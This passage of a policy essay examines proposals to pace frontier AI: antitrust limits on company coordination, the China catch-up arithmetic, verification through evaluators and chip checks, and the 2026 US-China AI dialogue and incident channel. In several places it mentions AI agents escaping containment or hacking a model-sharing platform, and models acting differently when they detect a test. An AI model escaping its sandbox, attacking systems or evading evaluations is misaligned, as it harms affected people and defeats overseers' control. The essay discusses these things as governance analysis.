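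Those statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since several chief executives can reach the same opinion separately. The closest thing to a deal was Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators, which concerned inspections rather than the pace of new models. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to keep executives from saying anything more specific, such as how long each would delay a model if the others did too.

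In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts questioned in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the authorities would help. The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and say whether it would object, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue advisory opinions. One expert wanted the agencies to answer such requests promptly. Another thought an industry standards body could address safety under existing law.

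They mainly worried that companies would use safety as a cover for limiting competition. One expert cited a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* might bar courts from weighing safety against lost competition. In that case, an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the court rejected the argument. A court could reject the safety argument for an agreement to slow AI in the same way, even if the companies were sincere. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse".

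Even a waiver would not be enough. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds frontier models, does not want to take part in coordination. American permission would also not settle whether coordination is legal in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only guidance it has issued since then to protect standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

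A law that limited every company's pace would avoid most of these problems, because companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. It would also bind Meta. One of the Chamber's experts preferred such a law, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own. But President Trump opposes strict regulation, largely because he thinks China would win if American companies slowed down.

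### What happens if China does not slow down

Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of the argument that a rival would continue anyway to the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Some critics of the employees' statement thought even its milder request was naive about China.

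The argument that China would not stop is a weak objection to a pause by one American company. If OpenAI stops for a few months and Google and Anthropic do not, OpenAI may lose customers, but the United States keeps its lead. The company mainly fears its American competitors, and Anthropic's explanation for changing its policy applies to them as much as to Chinese developers.

The objection is much stronger against a slowdown by all American companies, and its strength depends on the size of their lead. Suppose the lead is three months, roughly the measured gap. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept their normal speed, China would catch up in three months. If American companies went at half speed, China would catch up in six months. The Americans would have made three months' worth of progress by then, so their work would be delayed by three months, the same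 as with a complete stop.

At any speed, as long as China does not slow down, the United States can delay its own progress by no more than the length of its lead without losing that lead. A three-month lead would cover only a quarter of the shortest delay Amodei wants. Anthropic's target of a 12–24 month lead would cover the delay exactly, which helps explain why Amodei wants to keep the chip export controls while asking for a slowdown.

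But China might slow down somewhat even if it doesn't agree to, because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. The table assumes a three-month lead and American companies working at half speed.

| China's speed | Months until China draws level | American delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of normal | 6 | 3 months |
| 90% | 7.5 | 3.75 months |
| 75% | 12 | 6 months |
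| 60% | 30 | 15 months |
| 50% | Never | No limit |

To give Amodei a full year, China would have to slow to about 63% of its normal speed. Chinese companies' reliance on copying probably would not slow them that much, since they also do plenty of their own research. They might even speed up if they saw a chance to overtake. Nobody has good evidence of how they would respond, because American companies have never slowed down together for long enough.

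A long American slowdown with no Chinese response would use up the American lead, as the objection holds. But American companies could still slow down for a shorter time, using part of the lead for the most urgent safety work and returning to full speed before it ran out. The objection is most persuasive to people who expect even a short Chinese lead to do lasting harm.

If both countries slowed down equally, the American lead would not change. The remaining worry is that one side would cheat, and Chinese officials have at least as much reason to worry about this as American officials do. They can see that American companies are ahead and that the American president has rejected a slowdown, so it is easy to argue in Beijing that the Americans would not stop if China did.

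### Promises that depend on what others do

One answer is for each company to promise to slow down if the others do. Anthropic's revised policy comes close to this, since it ties the company's precautions to those of its competitors. A company gives up little by making such a promise if nobody else joins, so the promise is easier to make than one to stop alone. But if every company waits for another to go first, all of them can keep their promises without anyone slowing down. The companies therefore need to specify in their promises what counts as slowing down, the date by which it must happen, and who decides whether it has.

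Amodei relies more on setting an example. He writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators fits his account. But giving a few outsiders desks and badges costs far less than holding back a profitable model, so the promise is weak evidence that companies would copy an expensive precaution.

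Competitors also need to know whether their rivals have kept their promises. A company can develop a powerful model months before it tells anyone, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators could help because they see work in progress. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's evaluators can publish a bad report but cannot make the company stop.

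Evaluators are also less convincing to a foreign government. METR, which Amodei suggests for the job, is American, and Chinese officials would have no particular reason to trust it. Neither government would be likely to let the other's experts work inside its leading laboratories, where they could learn how to build the models they had come to check.

Checking the chips would reveal less. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. This could show whether a country had kept to a limit on the size of training runs. But both governments would have to trust the chips and the inspectors,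 and China already suspects that Nvidia's chips pose security risks.

Such checks work best against training that runs for months on tens of thousands of chips in one place. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because much of it consists of a model producing answers, which from outside looks like a model serving customers. An AI system doing research on better AI looks similar. Amodei wants a speed limit on that research, and an inspector would probably have to read the system's work to know whether a company was breaking the limit. The employees' statement had more than 1,300 signatures by the time Fudenberg and Koh described it. They say the signers wanted governments to help develop the tools for pacing AI, which implies that the tools are not ready.

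## The US–China talks of 2026 and the case that safety serves security

Precautions other than slowing AI development may set a country back very little, or even make it stronger. In September 2026, the month he rejected a slowdown, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. Supporters argue that such talks make the United States more secure even if it does not trust China.

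### Precautions that make a country stronger

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the general argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the think tank CNAS. He accepted that the United States should try to stay ahead of its rivals in technology, but warned that superiority is not the same as security. A lead may deter an enemy from attacking, but it does nothing to prevent accidents, sabotage or unforeseen interactions between complex systems. It may add to these dangers, because rivals copy new weapons and often spend less on making them safe. Danzig expected the American military to lose control of some of what it built, and wanted it to plan for such failures with its opponents as well as its allies.

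Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania of Georgetown University applied similar reasoning to rival states in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019). They thought the United States, China and Russia could discuss how to test AI and how to communicate in a crisis while continuing to compete, an approach they called "pragmatic engagement".

Weapons are the simplest example. An army gains little from fielding a drone first if its commanders can't predict what the drone will attack, so tests that make it reliable also make it more useful.

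Guarding models against theft also serves both aims, since a stolen model could help a rival catch up or a criminal do harm. Some of the same measures help contain the model itself. For example, OpenAI took its frontier training off the live internet, which made it harder for a model to escape and probably harder for a thief to steal one.

Talking to a rival can prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. In their view, the United States can cooperate on this without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing down.

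Talks can also reveal how a rival is doing. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said at an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI and "what are their successes and failures" (quoted in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Better information of this kind might have prevented the panic over the missile gap.

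But Chu also said that a country that cuts itself off cannot understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That is a good argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but it gives officials in Beijing less reason to describe their failures to people who want to exploit them.

The two countries do not share all these interests equally. The United States has more to lose from theft because it is ahead. It would also like Chinese weapons to be reliable enough not to start a war by mistake, but not so reliable that they would help China win a war. A safety measure is easiest to share when it prevents accidents without improving performance. In 1962 the Kennedy administration publicly described its new electronic locks for nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviets to adopt something similar. The locks made unauthorised use harder but did not make the weapons more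 destructive.

AI has fewer clear examples of this kind. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer in one respect, but also more useful to an army. Methods of testing models and isolating them from other computers are more like the locks, though even these can speed up a developer that would otherwise have had to work them out itself.

### From San Francisco to Washington

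Fudan University traces the government talks on AI to the summit between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. American and Chinese officials held their first meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and says it produced no major agreement.

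Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government is known to have planned otherwise, so the promise required them to give up little. It also didn't prevent a president from making the decision personally while relying on an AI system's mistaken report that missiles were on their way.

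Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which ones, he replied "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Four days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Concern had risen in both countries after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. By July, however, the governments had announced few details of the talks.

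The idea of a warning system became public on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how this would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

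The two men also run the trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. This arrangement gives AI safety the attention of powerful officials who meet often, but it could also allow an unrelated dispute to halt the talks. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

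Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York meeting. At the White House he urged both countries to keep AI under human control and said their competition should be healthy, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship' as Xi urges US, China to keep AI* (2026). Trump had said he expected no guardrails from the summit, and in a sense he was right, since neither government accepted a limit on its AI. They agreed only to talk and to set up a way to warn each other.

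### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own account on 26 September. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of the eight.

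| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning system | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel "for AI incidents" |

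The American and Chinese accounts agree on almost everything except what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but Chinese officials kept using "AI". The difference would matter only if someone later read "SI incidents" in the older, narrower sense of superintelligence, which would exclude most of what might go wrong in the next few years.

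China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the aims a little differently. He said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That wording does not obviously cover loss of control, although Xi had raised human control at the same summit.

According to the Chinese account, the two militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In a crisis over Taiwan, the memorandum could matter more than the AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit. But it quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought such working-level arrangements could make stability between the two countries outlast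 the leaders' personal friendship.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

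Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Many headlines reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase seems to come from an interview Trump gave to NBC, not from a joint text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a second-hand account that may not give his exact words, quotes him as saying "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and then "we didn't get into the definition". China's official report of the meeting, edited by Xiong, does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation.

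Trump's remark shows that he had warmed to the word "guardrails" since September, but it is poor evidence of an agreement, because two leaders who have not discussed what "minimum" means may mean different things by it.

Bessent described something more specific the next day. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should take part in military decisions involving AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the idea from the same interview:

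- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to hit, so it would rule out much of what Russia and Ukraine already do. Under the third, a general could approve an operation and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets, so it would hardly change how the US or China fights. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The Chinese report does not mention the agreement, though Xi's call for AI to stay "under human control" is consistent with it.

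Danzig would have doubted its value even if the text had been clear. He thought that keeping people involved in operating new technologies brought small and shrinking benefits, because people increasingly rely on information from the machines and have less time to question it. A famous counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. But Petrov had a few minutes to think, and he had a reason for suspicion because the system showed only a handful of missiles. An officer approving hundreds of targets an hour has no comparable time to think or reason to suspect an error.

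Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that the two countries would go on competing for supremacy in AI. He called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He is probably right that the agreement doesn't affect competition in large operations, because these take days or weeks to plan and one person's approval adds almost no delay. He would be wrong about air defence or a battle between swarms of drones, where a side that needs a person to approve each shot could lose to one that doesn't. A rule for those cases would affect competition directly, and each side would want to know that the other was keeping to it, but nobody can tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

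Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected tariff cuts and the trade truce to be the main unresolved issues there. By early December, neither government had announced a decision on AI for the meeting.

### A channel without instructions

The incident channel is the most practical result of the year's talks, but the two governments have published almost nothing about how it will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify and what each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

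Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. The two governments agreed to create it in June 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn. Trained staff kept the link ready and tested it around the clock. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviets that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to help it. The Soviets might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

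The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 is a closer model for preventing accidents. For years, American and Soviet warships had followed, threatened and sometimes collided with one another. The two navies agreed not to aim guns at each other's ships in mock attacks, to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together, and to give notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. Naval officers met every year to review the incidents that still happened. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop.

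| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | An emergency, as the leaders judge | Specific dangerous acts at sea | A serious AI incident, undefined |
| Who runs it | Permanent staff in both capitals | The two navies | Not announced |
| What follows | The leaders decide | Officers report and review the incident | Not announced |
| Limits on weapons | None | None | None |

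A hotline can work without a definition of an emergency because leaders usually know when they are in one, but an AI incident may be harder to recognise. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the target had been Chinese, American officials would have had to learn of the attack from the company, work out what had happened and decide whether it was serious enough to report, while the agents might still have been spreading. Lim and Kok note that the plans for the channel do not yet involve private companies. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would be far too long for such a warning.

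In an invented example, an American AI agent escapes and disables part of a Chinese port. If the United States keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that China will mistake the damage for an attack and retaliate, doing 100 units of harm to the United States. A quick warning would cut that chance to 4%, reducing the expected harm from 10 units to 4. Sending it would be in the United States' interest if the embarrassment, and whatever the warning reveals about American technology, would do less than 6 units of harm.

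Now suppose the agent almost escapes but never leaves the laboratory. China has nothing to misread, so a warning would have only drawbacks for the United States. China could learn a lot from the near miss, as airlines do from each other's, but the United States has no selfish reason to share it unless China does the same. A channel based purely on self-interest would therefore carry news of accidents that had already crossed the border but very little about near misses.

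The recipient also has to believe the warning. A government that had attacked the port on purpose could use the same channel to call it an accident, so its word alone should not persuade anyone. If the United States also sent the technical details needed to shut the agent down, China would have a better reason to believe the warning, because a deliberate attacker would not want its attack to fail.

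Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the mechanism could work without strategic trust, since it only requires each side to accept that both are vulnerable. He said it would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. The governments have yet to publish these details.

A crisis channel, however well designed, doesn't help if one side won't answer. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese strategists have long suspected that crisis hotlines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Beijing may find an AI channel easier to accept, because Chinese companies can have accidents too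 and the channel doesn't involve American ships near the Chinese coast.

### Objections to talking

Talks could give away secrets. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that experts discuss how to test for loss of control, how to examine models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted systems. An American expert who explained a sandbox's weaknesses would also be showing Chinese intelligence where to look for them. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing" at the same event, starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would leak very little, but each side would also learn less than from a frank exchange.

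Another worry is that China could use the talks to buy time or win concessions. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since the United States tightened its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting and the talks have not slowed American development. The danger would grow if the two governments negotiated a pause, because a state that was behind could use the talks to catch up.

Critics of modest agreements also fear that these agreements replace real limits. A leader who can announce a dialogue and a hotline may feel less pressure to do anything that is expensive or slows development. The Cold War evidence is mixed. Small agreements did not prevent larger ones, since a treaty banning most nuclear tests followed the 1963 hotline within two months, and the superpowers signed their first limits on strategic missiles the day after the Incidents at Sea agreement. But the hotline did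 not slow the arms race, and the Soviet ICBM force grew from roughly a hundred to about 1,500 between 1963 and 1972.

James Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, does not think arms control suits AI yet. At the Brookings event he said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Sheehan hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, supported the warning channel but expected little change in the competition, since companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

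The hardest objection for Danzig's side to answer is that some precautions do slow a country down. Zhang and Du accept this, and describe the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The narrow cooperation they propose leaves out the precaution Amodei considers most urgent, an extra year or two of safety work. A government that adopted every measure that served its own interest would have better-guarded models and fewer misunderstandings with China, but it could still build a system that nobody could control.

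Talks could reduce the competitive disadvantage of some of the slower precautions. If American and Chinese developers each spent two months testing a model before release, neither would fall behind the other, and each government would worry less about its own companies' delay if it knew about the other's. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could be a start. But Chinese developers have rarely published safety reports, so American officials would have little to check Chinese claims against. Officials would also learn nothing from pre-release tests about the models that companies in either country were already using privately to build the next ones.
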